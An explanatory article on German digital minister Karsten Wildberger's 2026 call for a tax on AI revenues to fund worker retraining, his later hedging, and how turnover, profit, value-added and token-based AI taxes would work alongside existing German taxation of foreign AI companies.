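# Karsten Wildberger's proposal to tax AI revenues in Germany

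## What Wildberger proposed and how he qualified it

On 13 October 2026 the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* published an interview in which Karsten Wildberger, Germany's federal minister for digital affairs, called for a tax on the very high revenues that companies make with artificial intelligence. The tax would help pay to retrain workers whose jobs AI changes. The German press calls the idea the *KI-Steuer*, or AI tax. By that afternoon Wildberger had said he was not talking about new taxes, and six weeks later he called a tax a long-term option. He gave no rate or date for it and presented no draft law.

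Wildberger ran Ceconomy, the parent company of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, until he joined the federal government in May 2025 as head of a new ministry for digital affairs and the modernisation of the state. He belongs to the Christian Democrats (CDU), who govern with their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, and with the Social Democrats (SPD).

Wildberger can argue for an AI tax in cabinet or in a newspaper, but his ministry would not write the bill. German ministers run their own departments within guidelines that the chancellor sets, and the finance ministry, which went to the SPD when the coalition formed, drafts the government's tax bills. Most of the spending would also fall outside his ministry, because retraining, the other half of his idea, is mainly a matter for the labour ministry and the Federal Employment Agency. His remarks are best read as one minister's opinion,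 and the government had not agreed on the proposal beforehand.

### The interview

Wildberger had made both parts of the argument before the interview. In spring 2026 he said that AI would eliminate jobs, but also that growth would bring in higher tax receipts. In early September he was still mainly optimistic about the economy, and the lead of dpa-AFX's *Wildberger* (2026) reports that he expected high growth rates from the use of AI in German companies. In October he suggested for the first time that the state should take a share of AI revenues to deal with the consequences.

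Wildberger made the news by saying "we have to tax the extremely high turnover made with this technology" ("Den extrem hohen Umsatz mit dieser Technologie müssen wir besteuern"). He said Germany could use the money to finance the restructuring, and added that this was his approach "too", a reference to Microsoft founder Bill Gates, who has long wanted a tax on robots and AI. A heise online (2026) post that morning made the same connection. The *Tagesspiegel* instead took its headline from his hope that OpenAI and Google would not use the world as a test laboratory.

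Wildberger expects AI to bring more growth and change what people do at work, according to Frischholz in *Digitalminister will Steuer für KI-Umsätze*. He also expects more employment in the long run, but says many people will have to retrain first. Because retraining costs money, he argues that the companies that profit from AI have a duty to contribute. *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer* (Cornelißen, 2026), a commentary that argues against the tax, reports that the new work he had in mind was in the skilled trades and in care. Wildberger also said that, as a matter of principle, if growth and value creation ("Wachstum und Wertschöpfung") arise in Germany, taxes are due there as well.

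Wildberger wanted those who gain most from the AI transition to pay for it. This is a milder case for taxing AI than the one people often make. He did not argue that machines would leave the state without wage taxes, or that a tax should slow companies down when they replace staff. Because he expected more jobs in the end, he had little reason to fear a lasting loss of wage taxes. The tax could therefore in principle be temporary, though he did not say so.

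In the same interview, Wildberger said the greatest risk for Germany was becoming dependent on others for "deep tech", meaning technology based on hard scientific and engineering work. He named three companies as proof that Europe has capable suppliers: Black Forest Labs, Mistral of Paris, and Aleph Alpha, which has merged with a Canadian start-up. He also noted that Germany had seen a record number of start-ups in 2026, many in AI. His concern about dependence is in tension with the tax because, as Cornelißen objects, a tax on AI turnover would also fall on Mistral and Black Forest Labs. How badly it would hurt them depends on what exactly Germany taxed.

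### Turnover, profit and value added

A tax base is the amount to which a tax rate applies. In his two key sentences, Wildberger used terms for two different bases, turnover and value added. Most people who hear that a company should pay more tax think of a third, profit.

Suppose a small company in Germany sells an AI service for €10 million a year. It spends €6 million on goods and services from other companies, mainly computing power and access to another company's AI model, and €3 million on wages. Its turnover (*Umsatz*, or revenue) is all the money from sales before costs, €10 million. Its profit is what remains after costs, €1 million. Its value added (*Wertschöpfung*) is what the company itself adds to the goods and services it buys. This is turnover minus the €6 million spent on them, or €4 million, which equals wages plus profit.

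Suppose the state wants €300,000 from this company. The table shows the tax rate it would need on each base. It also shows how much the same rate would bring in if higher supplier prices pushed the company's bought-in costs up to €7 million, wiping out its profit.

| Tax base | Amount | Rate needed for €300,000 | Tax after the price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | €10 million | 3% | €300,000 |
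| Value added | €4 million | 7.5% | €225,000 |
| Profit | €1 million | 30% | €0 |

For this company, a 3% rate amounts to 30% of the profit in the good year, and in the bad year the company has to borrow or draw on its reserves to pay. A software group that kept half its turnover as profit would lose only 6% of that profit to the same tax. Young AI companies often have high sales but no profit, so a turnover tax without an exemption would be hard on the start-ups Wildberger praised. But the tax brings in steady revenue, and companies can't easily avoid it by moving profits to another country, which is the main reason governments find it attractive for foreign technology companies.

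Wildberger comes from electronics retail, where a company can take in billions and keep only a few cents of each euro, so it would be odd if he didn't know the difference between revenue and profit. He may still have used "Umsatz" (revenue) loosely to mean "a lot of money", as people do in interviews. The press took the word literally, and the term "AI revenue tax" follows that reading.

The trouble is that his remark about value creation leads somewhere else. Take an American company that develops and runs its model in California and sells €10 million worth of subscriptions to German customers. Its turnover from Germany is €10 million. Its value added in Germany is close to nothing, since the wages, the computers and the profit are all in America. A tax on turnover would catch this company; a tax on value created in Germany would miss it. With a German machine builder that uses AI to design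 better parts it is the other way round. The growth and the value creation are in Germany, but the company sells no AI, so it has no AI turnover to tax. (Growth itself cannot be a tax base. It is only the change in one.)

Cornelißen reads the value-creation remark as being about where big platforms' value creation should be taxed, an old dispute that has little to do with AI in particular. That reading is plausible and would make the two remarks easier to reconcile, but it depends on the further premise that German users and customers create part of the value of a service that a company produces abroad. Supporters of digital taxes make this argument, but Wildberger did not make it in the sentences the press quoted from the interview.

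### From the retreat to December

Wildberger retreated from his proposal in about nine hours. Deutschlandfunk published *Digitalminister Wildberger will KI-Umsätze in Deutschland besteuern* (2026) at 6:57 in the morning, and ntv published *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026) a quarter of an hour later. At 16:11, Unternehmen-Heute published *Wildberger setzt auf KI-Wachstum statt zusätzlicher KI-Steuer*, a report from the news agency dts with nearly the opposite message.

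Wildberger had told the broadcasters RTL and ntv, "I want growth through AI and am not talking about new taxes." He said that growth should come first and needed no additional tax. Strong growth would bring the state more money anyway, which Germany would need, and the rest could be discussed then. When the interviewers asked whether the big technology companies in particular should pay, he called it a discussion "we can have". He then asked how Germany could tax value creation it had not mastered. Germany had missed out on too much of it, he said, for example in platforms and payment systems, and had lost the jobs and tax receipts that came with it.

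His question is weak as an argument about tax technique. A country can tax a product it has no part in making by taxing sales to customers within its borders, and the turnover tax Wildberger had proposed that morning would do this. The question makes more sense as a political one about whether Germany should start a dispute over technology it cannot yet replace. That concern fits his warning about dependence, and it is a real objection to his own proposal.

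He went further at the Arbeitgebertag, the congress of the German employers' associations. Cornelißen, relying on the business daily *Handelsblatt*, quotes him as saying "Wir haben genug Steuern" (we have enough taxes) and calling the debate about his remark a "schwierige Verkürzung", an unfortunate abridgement. His complaint has some merit. His sentence about value creation begins with *wenn*, which can mean "if" or "when". Read as "when growth arises here, taxes are due here", it already puts growth before tax, as he insisted in the afternoon. But his sentence about turnover, which nobody shortened, contains no such condition. There he said plainly "müssen wir besteuern" (we must tax).

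He had not ruled out a tax at a later date, and six weeks later he said so more openly. *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe*, an agency report of 24 November carried by Unternehmen-Heute, covers his remarks at an event held by the magazine Politico. Wildberger said that AI first had to come into use and produce additional growth, and that in the longer term, once the growth was there, one could think about other models. Germany would then also need the receipts from existing taxes, he said, to deal "at least in part" with the resulting problems on the labour market and to move people into other jobs.

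He was also a little more open to taxing the large digital companies than he had been in October. He considered it a very legitimate question whether they contribute enough to society, given their market power and profits. But he would ask just as forcefully what Europe needs to have such a platform of its own, because a successful one could contribute far more through its value creation than a tax would raise. His mention of profits introduced a third possible tax base, after turnover and value creation in October.

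The November version is easier to defend in a coalition than the original, but the money may come too late or not at all. An office worker who loses a job to software needs retraining that year, while tax receipts rise only after companies have adopted AI, made more money with it and filed their returns, and only if Wildberger's forecast is right. If growth is slow and the job losses are quick, the plan produces no money when people need it most. The tax from the October interview would have raised some money as soon as companies were selling AI, whether or not the German economy was growing. Wildberger's "at least in part" suggests that he sees the difficulty, but he did not say where the rest of the money would come from.

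On 1 December the news agency dpa published another interview with Wildberger, again mainly about growth. According to dpa-AFX's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* (2026), he expects strong growth and new jobs, subject to conditions. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* reports that he also said AI could make it harder for young people to start a career, and called this a "Generationenaufgabe", a task for a generation. This differs somewhat from the problem he described in October. Retraining as a carer or an electrician helps people who lose a job, but someone who never gets a first job needs something else, perhaps an apprenticeship or a subsidised post. Money that the law reserved for retraining might not reach them.

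### What he left open

Wildberger did not specify a rate, a precise tax base, who would pay, an exemption threshold for companies or a starting date. Nor did he say whether Germany should act alone or with the European Union. Some of these gaps are normal, because ministers propose ideas before the figures have been worked out, and officials can set the rate later. But he also gave no figure for the cost of retraining, so the rate needed to fund it cannot be estimated from his proposal.

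The gap in the tax base is more serious, because journalists who heard the same sentence on the same day described different taxes. Frischholz described a tax on the turnover of AI companies, while Deutschlandfunk reported a tax on turnover generated with the help of AI. The narrower version would apply to perhaps a few dozen sellers of models and AI services, but the wider one could reach a bank that answers its customers with a chatbot, or the machine builder from the example above. Wildberger's phrase "Umsatz mit dieser Technologie" allows either reading, and he did not clarify it afterwards.

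Much of the politics would depend on the tax's threshold. With a low threshold, or none, European start-ups would pay along with everyone else. A high threshold would protect them, but the tax would then fall mostly on a handful of American companies and become a trade issue rather than a retraining one. Asked about the technology giants, Wildberger said it was a discussion one could have, which leaves both options open.

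On timing, Wildberger said only "when the growth is there". He did not say how much growth would be enough or who would judge, and Germany's economy might grow by 1% or 3% for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. His language has also shifted on whether the tax would be German or European. In October he spoke of taxes due "hierzulande" (in this country), and in November of a platform for Europe. By then António Costa, the president of the European Council, had proposed an EU-wide levy, and the coalition had already agreed to examine a German levy on large platforms.

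As a fallback, Wildberger suggested paying for retraining with the growing revenue from existing taxes, which requires no new law. This works only to the extent that the companies earning the money pay tax on it in Germany, and many of the largest sellers of AI are American.

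## How foreign AI companies are taxed in Germany today

Germany already taxes AI bought from abroad, but nearly all of this tax is value added tax (VAT) on private subscriptions. The foreign seller itself usually pays very little German tax, because its profit is taxable mainly in the countries where its staff work and where it holds its software.

A hypothetical company sells AI services worth €100 million a year in Germany before VAT, €40 million to consumers and €60 million to businesses. It develops its model in America, and its customers sign contracts with a sister company in Ireland. Its German subsidiary, an office in Munich that advises customers, has costs of €10 million a year.

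### VAT

A consumer in Germany pays 19% VAT on an AI subscription wherever the seller is based, because EU law taxes digital services at the rate of the country where the private customer lives. A subscription that costs €20 before tax therefore comes to €23.80. The seller can pay this VAT without a German office by registering in one EU country and filing a single quarterly return there. That country's tax authority then sends Germany its share.

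In the example, consumers pay €7.6 million in VAT on top of their €40 million. The company only passes this money on to the state. The rate is the same as for a washing machine, so the tax does not single out AI.

The state normally keeps no VAT on sales to businesses. The foreign company sends a bill without VAT, and the German customer declares the 19% in its own tax return (the "reverse charge"), then deducts the same amount in the same return. On €60 million of sales, customers declare and deduct €11.4 million. Banks, insurers and hospitals are the main exception, because most of their services are exempt from VAT and they can't reclaim the VAT on their purchases. If they accounted for a tenth of the €60 million in sales, the state would keep about €1.1 million.

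### Tax on profit

Companies in Germany pay corporate income tax, a solidarity surcharge on that tax, and trade tax, which goes to the municipality. Together these come to about 30% of profit, or 33% in Munich. In 2025 the Bundestag voted to cut the corporate income tax rate from 15% to 10% in yearly steps starting in 2028.

A foreign company owes these taxes only if it has a permanent establishment in Germany, meaning a fixed presence such as a branch or its own data centre. Staff who regularly conclude contracts in its name can also create one. Website sales alone don't create a permanent establishment, however large they are. Germany's tax treaties with the United States and Ireland both contain this rule.

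Many groups set up a German subsidiary instead. As a German company, it pays German tax on its own profit, which depends on what the group pays it, since the group is often its only customer. The group could otherwise choose whatever price suited it, so tax law requires the price that two unrelated companies would agree on. This rule is called the arm's-length principle, and the field is called transfer pricing. An independent firm that advised customers on someone else's software, and lost nothing if the software failed, would get its costs back plus a few percent, so the group pays its subsidiary about that much. The rest of what the group earns from German customers goes to the group companies that own the software and bear the risk.

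With a mark-up of 8%, the Munich office receives €10.8 million for its €10 million of costs. It pays about €0.24 million in tax on the €0.8 million profit.

| German tax on €100 million of sales | Calculation | What Germany keeps |
|---|---|---|
| VAT, consumers | 19% of €40 million | €7.6 million |
| VAT, businesses | 19% of €60 million, then reclaimed | normally nothing |
| Corporate and trade tax | about 30% of €0.8 million | €0.24 million |
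| Withholding tax on licences | ordinary use of software is exempt | nothing |

The company's own tax is thus about 0.25% of its German sales. A stricter tax inspector would collect little more, since doubling the mark-up to 16% would bring in only another €0.24 million. To collect the €3 million that a 3% turnover tax would raise on the same sales, Germany would need a mark-up of 100%, which no sales office could justify.

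The arrangement does have one advantage for Germany, because a subsidiary on a cost-plus contract makes a profit every year, even when its group is losing billions.

The last row of the table covers payments for rights. A German company that licenses a copyright or patent from abroad must withhold 15% of the fee, plus the surcharge, and pay it to the German state. But the finance ministry does not count ordinary use of software as such a licence, and a chatbot subscription or online access to a model is normally ordinary use or a service. The tax can apply when a German software company buys the right to build a foreign model into its product and sell copies. Even then, the treaties with the United States and Ireland reduce the rate to zero for companies that qualify, while the treaty with China allows 10%.

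The businesses in the example deduct the €60 million as a cost, which lowers their taxable profit unless AI saves or earns them at least as much. If it earns them more, Germany taxes the gain at the usual rate. This part of Wildberger's idea already works without a new law. For example, a machine builder in Stuttgart that grows because of AI pays its additional tax in Stuttgart and Berlin.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

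OpenAI is similar to the invented company. It has a small office in Germany, its largest European market. Germany Trade & Invest's *OpenAI Expands to Germany* (2025) reports that when OpenAI announced this office, its first in the country, one reason it gave was that Germany had more users, paying subscribers and developers building on its technology than any other European country. heise online's *Charm offensive* describes a small team in the Munich office for corporate customers and developers, and the news site The Decoder lists the planned work as sales, development, communications and policy.

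OpenAI contracts with users in the EU through its Dublin company, which became their direct provider on 15 February 2024, according to The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland*. OpenAI Ireland's *Abridged Financial Statements* for that year, which The Currency has published, illustrate cost-plus. The company had 17 employees on average. Its parent pays it its costs plus a mark-up, and it acts only as an agent in contracts with customers, so it does not book the full price as its own revenue. Its retained profit grew by about €0.4 million over the year. At the end of December it owed €27 million in VAT, more than sixty times that increase.

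The accounts don't break down the VAT by country, so Germany's share is unknown. But they show that very large sales can run through a European subsidiary and leave hardly any profit there. Ireland is in much the same position as Germany, and the rest of the money goes to America.

OpenAI's German figures are harder to find. OpenAI's entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), still had the Irish company's 2024 accounts attached in August 2026. A separate German company might not reveal much more, because small German companies may publish a balance sheet without sales or profit figures.

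Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also has offices in Munich, London, Paris and Zurich, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to create 200 jobs in Dublin by 2027* (2026). Its revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose elevenfold in a year. The 200 new jobs in Dublin are in sales, engineering and finance, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland* (2026). Little is publicly known about what the Munich office earns or pays in tax.

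Much more is known about Microsoft, because EU rules now require large groups to publish their figures country by country. Microsoft's *Report on Corporate Income Tax Information* for the year to June 2025 lists 3,471 employees in Germany, revenue of $11.7 billion and a profit before tax of $661 million, less than 6% of revenue. Microsoft paid $174 million in income tax there and put the tax due for the year at $221 million. These figures cover all its products, from Windows to video games, and Microsoft does not report AI separately.

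Microsoft owed a third of its German profit in tax. Its German tax is low because that profit is low, not because it gets a reduced rate. Most of its German companies do sales, marketing or administration, while the lucrative software rights are held in places such as Ireland, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Microsoft zahlt 6,3 Milliarden Dollar Steuern in der EU* explains.

Microsoft reported a profit of $47.1 billion in Ireland, where it had 6,654 employees. According to the American think tank ITEP, that was 38% of the group's worldwide income and 3% of its staff. Of 100 large American drug, medical device and technology groups, 35 name Ireland in their accounts, according to Democracy Challenged's *Who pays Irish corporate tax?* (2026). Together, these 35 paid about €19.9 billion in tax there, and Eli Lilly, Microsoft and Apple accounted for 80% of it.

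### The 15 percent minimum tax

More than 140 countries have backed a minimum tax meant to discourage profit-shifting. It applies to groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If such a group pays less than 15% on its profit in any country, a top-up tax makes up the difference.

The country where profit is booked has the first claim to the top-up tax, and Ireland has introduced its own. If the invented company's Irish sister pays 12.5%, Ireland collects the 2.5 points needed to reach the 15% minimum. The Munich office already pays about 30%, so no top-up is due in Germany. The minimum tax therefore raises the tax on profit booked in Ireland but does not move that profit to Germany. Microsoft, which has been subject to the rules since its 2025 fiscal year, expected no material effect on its results.

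If the first country does not collect the tax, the parent company's country may do so. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may collect it. Under an arrangement the participating countries agreed in January 2026, these two fallback rules no longer apply to groups with an American parent. Such groups remain subject to American minimum tax rules instead, although each country may still top up the tax on profits booked on its own territory.

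The exemption matters when a group pays little tax in America. According to a trade union report described in *Palantir zahlt weltweit kaum Steuern* (Ruprecht, 2026), the American data analysis company Palantir pays only a tenth of what the minimum tax would require. Germany can no longer use the fallback rule to claim part of such a shortfall. It would not have received much from a typical AI company anyway, because the rule divides the money among countries based on staff and physical assets, and a small office in Munich has few of either.

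n-tv's *Trumps Steuerpolitik kostete Deutschland bereits 23 Milliarden Euro* (2026) connects the exemption with a study that puts Germany's losses from President Trump's tax policy at €23 billion. Most of that must have other causes, such as the low American corporate tax rate, because groups do not have to file their top-up returns for 2026 until 2028.

### Where the value is created

Wildberger has said that value created in Germany should be taxed there. This supports a new German tax claim on OpenAI or Microsoft only if German customers create part of the value of what the companies sell.

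The companies deny this. In *Context on our country-by-country tax footprint*, Bullwinkel, Microsoft's deputy general counsel for Europe, defends the company's tax structure as reflecting where its people work, where it invests, and where "functions, assets, and risks occur". That is a fair summary of the international rule, but Microsoft's own figures do not fit it well. Its profit per employee was about $7.1 million in Ireland and $190,000 in Germany. One employee in Ireland surely does not create as much value as 37 in Germany. The gap makes sense only if assets count for far more than people, and a group can place assets such as software rights in a country of its choice.

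That is a good objection to booking the profits in Ireland, but it doesn't show that they belong in Germany. If each country taxed Microsoft's worldwide profit of $123.6 billion in proportion to its share of the staff, Germany, with 1.5% of employees, would tax about $1.9 billion. That is almost three times today's figure, and probably generous, since it counts a salesman in Munich the same as an engineer at headquarters near Seattle. Most of the profit now booked in Ireland would go to the United States.

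Germany would have much more profit to tax if profits were allocated by sales. It accounts for roughly 4% of Microsoft's turnover, which would give it about $5 billion of profit to tax, though this is a rough estimate because the country figures include dealings between Microsoft's own companies. Turki (2026), in *While Germany waits, big tech's tax gap grows*, reports a study that uses a different rule from today's to decide where Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix should pay tax, and finds a "tax gap" of nearly €300 billion. That gap exists only if one accepts that the profits should be taxed somewhere other than where today's rule places them.

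The usual argument is that users help to make the product. This is strongest for social networks, where users write the posts and view the advertisements. It applies only partly to AI. Companies can use private customers' conversations to improve their models, but they generally promise not to do so by default for business customers, who spend more in the example. Companies have also trained these models on German books and websites. But this material helps to answer questions from Brazil as much as from Germany, so it is a reason to pay the authors and has little to do with where subscribers live.

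Germany exports so much that it should be careful with the principle that buyers create value. Under that principle, Chinese drivers create part of the value of a BMW, and China could claim the right to tax part of the profit that BMW now pays tax on in Bavaria.

Companies can move software rights more easily than customers, so a tax tied to customers is harder to avoid. This is a better argument for taxing in the market country than value creation. The market country also provides the courts and networks that a seller relies on. Governments partly accepted this reasoning in 2021, when they agreed in outline that market countries should be able to tax a quarter of the profit that the largest and most profitable groups make above a 10% margin. The plan might have added $1 billion to Microsoft's taxable profit in Germany, but it never came into force.

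Even that plan would have brought in nothing from OpenAI for 2025, because it divides profits and OpenAI had none. The company took in $13 billion that year and spent $34 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic as profitable and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026, though cash flow is not the same as taxable profit. Germany would have to tax AI companies' sales to collect money from them before they are profitable.

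## What would count as AI revenue

A tax on AI sales needs a rule for separating them from other sales. This is easy for OpenAI, which sells hardly anything else, but harder for Microsoft, which sells AI alongside many other products. Read broadly, Wildberger's proposal could also cover advertising in chatbots, or all sales by any company that uses AI. American politicians and researchers have proposed taxing tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or the computing power used to process them.

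Invoices show the price of a chatbot subscription, but for nearly all other AI revenue, the tax office would have to rely on an estimate, usually the taxpayer's own.

### Subscriptions and access to models

The simplest version would tax what customers in Germany pay for chatbot subscriptions and for access to models through a programming interface, which software companies usually buy by the token. The seller would owe the tax and already has the figures. The authorities could roughly check them, because a foreign seller's VAT return shows its total sales to German consumers, and an Irish company must also report its sales to each business customer elsewhere in the EU. These filings don't break sales down by product, so they would be enough to check OpenAI, but an auditor checking Microsoft, which also sells many other products, would need its internal accounts.

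Companies could avoid such a tax fairly easily. A German car maker could have its Austrian subsidiary buy the licences for the whole group. The law could prevent this by taxing AI where employees use it, but the seller doesn't always know where that is. The seller could also charge less for the model and more for support in the same contract.

The tax would also count some revenue twice when a company resells access to another firm's model as part of its own service. If the German company from the earlier example sells AI services for €10 million and spends €4 million of that on such access, then at a 3% rate the model's owner would pay €120,000 and the German company €300,000. Together that is 4.2% of what the final customers spend. A group that builds its own model and sells the finished service would pay only €300,000 on the same sales. The tax would therefore favour large groups that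 do everything themselves, most of which are American.

Germany could let the reseller deduct AI purchases on which its supplier has already paid the tax. The reseller would then owe €180,000, and the total would be €300,000 however many companies were involved. This would require more paperwork, since every reseller would need proof that its supplier had paid. The main American bill on the subject, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act of August 2026, covers companies that develop a model and companies that sell access to one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). Unless such a law includes a deduction, two companies can owe tax on the same use of a model.

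### An office subscription with an AI assistant

Much AI reaches customers inside a product they already had. In 2025, for example, Microsoft raised the price of its consumer office subscription when it added its Copilot assistant. Suppose a supplier has a million German subscribers who pay €7 a month before VAT, and it raises the price to €10 when it adds an assistant. It also sells the assistant separately for €20. The whole package costs the supplier €2.50 a month per subscriber, including €0.50 to run the AI.

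The supplier now takes in €120 million a year. The taxable part depends on how the law divides the €10.

| Allocation rule | AI part of €10 | AI sales per year | Tax at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise: €10 minus €7 | €3.00 | €36 million | €1.08 million |
| Separate prices: €20 out of €27 | €7.41 | €88.9 million | €2.67 million |
| Cost: €0.50 out of €2.50 | €2.00 | €24 million | €0.72 million |

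The highest result is almost four times the lowest, although the customers, the product and the tax rate are the same. None of the three results is obviously wrong. The price rise is the extra amount customers paid, but it can be calculated only while there is an old price to compare with. A supplier could also raise the price six months before adding the assistant and attribute the increase to inflation.

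Some companies already have these figures, because accountants use separate prices to divide the revenue from a package when they regard its parts as distinct products. But the supplier sets the separate price. If it cut the assistant's price to €5, the AI part would fall from €7.41 to €4.17, and if it stopped selling the assistant separately, there would be no price to use. The cost rule relies on internal figures that an outsider can hardly check. Under that rule, the AI part also shrinks as computing gets cheaper, even if customers value the assistant more every year.

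VAT law has a blunter rule for some packages, under which the whole package is taxed like its main part if the other part is only an accessory. Either all €10 of the subscription would then count as AI revenue or none of it would. A law could also count a flat share of the price as AI revenue, such as 20% for any office package with an assistant, which would be arbitrary but would avoid the audit.

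Cornelißen expects that almost every piece of software will contain an AI model within a few years and that there will be permanent disputes over what counts as AI revenue. This seems right where AI is bundled with other software. The objection is weaker against a tax that covers only AI sold on its own, although such a tax would push suppliers to stop selling it separately.

### Free AI and advertising

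A supplier can also add AI without raising the price. If the office supplier had kept charging €7, the price-rise rule would give no AI revenue, while the separate-prices rule would still assign €5.19 of the €7 to the assistant. For a free product, such as a search engine that writes its own answers, every allocation rule gives zero because there is no price to divide.

Companies that earn money in other ways can afford to give AI away. A tax on AI sales would therefore be easier for Google or Microsoft to avoid than for OpenAI or Mistral, which depend on selling AI.

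If a free chatbot shows advertisements, its operator would owe tax on what advertisers pay to reach people in Germany. Advertising systems record roughly where they show each advertisement, and digital services taxes in Europe already use such records. It would be harder to decide which advertisements count as AI revenue. An advertisement inside a chatbot's answer clearly does. The status of one beside ordinary search results, below an AI-written answer, is less clear, and Google might avoid the tax by moving it further down the page. Social networks also use AI to choose which advertisement each person sees, so nearly all of Meta's turnover would be AI revenue under a wide definition. Operators could also replace advertisements with commissions on what users buy through the chatbot, so the law would have to cover those too.

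### The turnover of companies that use AI

Companies that use AI would pay the tax under the widest reading of Wildberger's sentence. Taxing their whole turnover would be absurd, because a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its posters would owe the tax on its bread sales. The tax would have to cover only the turnover that results from using AI, and no company knows that figure. The Federal Statistical Office surveys companies on whether they use AI, which is a much simpler question. If a machine builder's sales rise by 5% after its engineers start using AI, some of the rise may come from a new product or a competitor's bankruptcy. The company could also lower its tax by attributing the rise to its engineers instead of AI.

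Birgit Janik, head of tax at the e-commerce association bevh, objects to this version in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Steuer würde Fortschritt und Produktivität verteuern* (2026), arguing that taxing the use of AI would in effect tax progress and productivity. The association's members use AI far more than they sell it. Her objection is weaker against a 3% tax on AI sellers, though that would also affect users if it raised prices.

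### The definition in the EU AI Act

Germany could use the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act. It covers machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes chatbots, but also many spam filters, bank fraud checks and programs that recommend films.

The definition's breadth does little harm in the AI Act, because most systems that meet it carry few duties or none. In a tax law, all of them would be taxed. The European Commission's guidelines exclude some simple software but leave much to case-by-case assessment, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue that their products fall just outside the definition. The definition can also settle whether the office subscription contains an AI system, but not how much of the €10 pays for it.

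The Act's narrower category of general-purpose AI models would work better. It covers models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the Commission treats the computing power used in training as a rough test. Germany could tax revenue from access to these models and from services that consist mainly of using one. This would leave out the spam filter and the bank's fraud check, but also some expensive specialised AI, such as systems that read X-rays. Tax offices and companies would still argue about what counts as "mainly", but over far fewer products.

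American bills take similar approaches. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act applies to large "foundation models", on which other companies build their products. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a public stake in AI companies. That proposal instead covers companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts related to listed activities, which range from data centres to AI services and advanced robotics. The threshold excludes small companies, but someone still has to decide which of a large company's receipts are "related".

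### Taxing tokens

Taxing tokens might avoid arguments about prices, and AI companies already count them to bill business customers. But a fixed charge per token would take a larger share of the price of cheaper models. A charge of €0.50 per million tokens would equal 250% of the price of a small model that sells for €0.20 per million, and 2.5% of the price of an advanced one that sells for €20.

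Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California in 2026, proposed taxing large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data they process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). He did not say what fraction. If a unit means a token, even a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, several times what developers have typically charged for that much use of an advanced model.

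Most of the more detailed proposals use a percentage instead, which makes them revenue taxes in effect. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. Amodei called this a reasonable solution although it was against his own economic interest. His idea is usually called a token tax, but it is the American idea closest to what Wildberger said in October.

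Irwin, Wu and Barez, three Oxford researchers, also define their token tax as a percentage of the bill. Their 2026 paper, *Position*, gives the example of a 10% tax that adds $0.10 to a $1 charge. They want the money to go to the country where people use the AI, even if the data centre is elsewhere, and would exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold. They prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations because a developer that made its model twice as efficient would pay half the computing tax for the same text, while the number of tokens would stay the same. A fixed charge per token would therefore raise the same amount, but the percentage tax they propose would fall as soon as the developer passed the saving on to customers.

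Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which combines both measures. PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes a tax of 2% on the market value of the tokens a company processes or 3% on its AI revenue, whichever is higher. Both rates rise when unemployment exceeds 5%. Casar said in an interview quoted on TaxProf Blog that using both measures would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token".

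The token measure is more useful for taxing free AI. A company that sells all its tokens at market price pays 3% of its revenue. The 2% charge on the tokens' market value applies only when revenue falls below two thirds of that value. A company that processes tokens worth €90 million and takes in €30 million for them would owe €1.8 million instead of €0.9 million. The tax would therefore cover an assistant that a software company gives away with its office programs. The tax office would still face the bundling problem, because it would have to set a market value for the tokens of a model that nobody sells separately, but at least the number of tokens is known.

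The rising rate in Casar's tax also deals with the weakness in Wildberger's timing, because the tax would raise more per euro of sales when people lose their jobs.

### Who should pay for business use

The American proposals differ most on business use. Steyer's campaign said his tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and spare consumers. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood instead argue in *The future of tax policy* (2026) for taxing consumer chatbots and exempting AI that companies use in manufacturing or research. A tax on business use would build up along the supply chain, as in the resale example, and would discourage investment that makes the economy more productive. Irwin and colleagues adopt the same exemption.

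This is sound tax theory, but the exemption would defeat most of Wildberger's purpose. The invented AI company from the previous section sells €60 million of its €100 million to businesses. With the exemption, a 3% tax would raise €1.2 million, all of it from private subscriptions. An insurer that replaced its call centre with a chatbot would contribute nothing to retraining, though a student who subscribes to one would. The tax would be much like a higher VAT rate on chatbots. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, says governments should extend VAT to digital services it doesn't yet cover instead of creating a new tax, but Germany already charges VAT on AI subscriptions.

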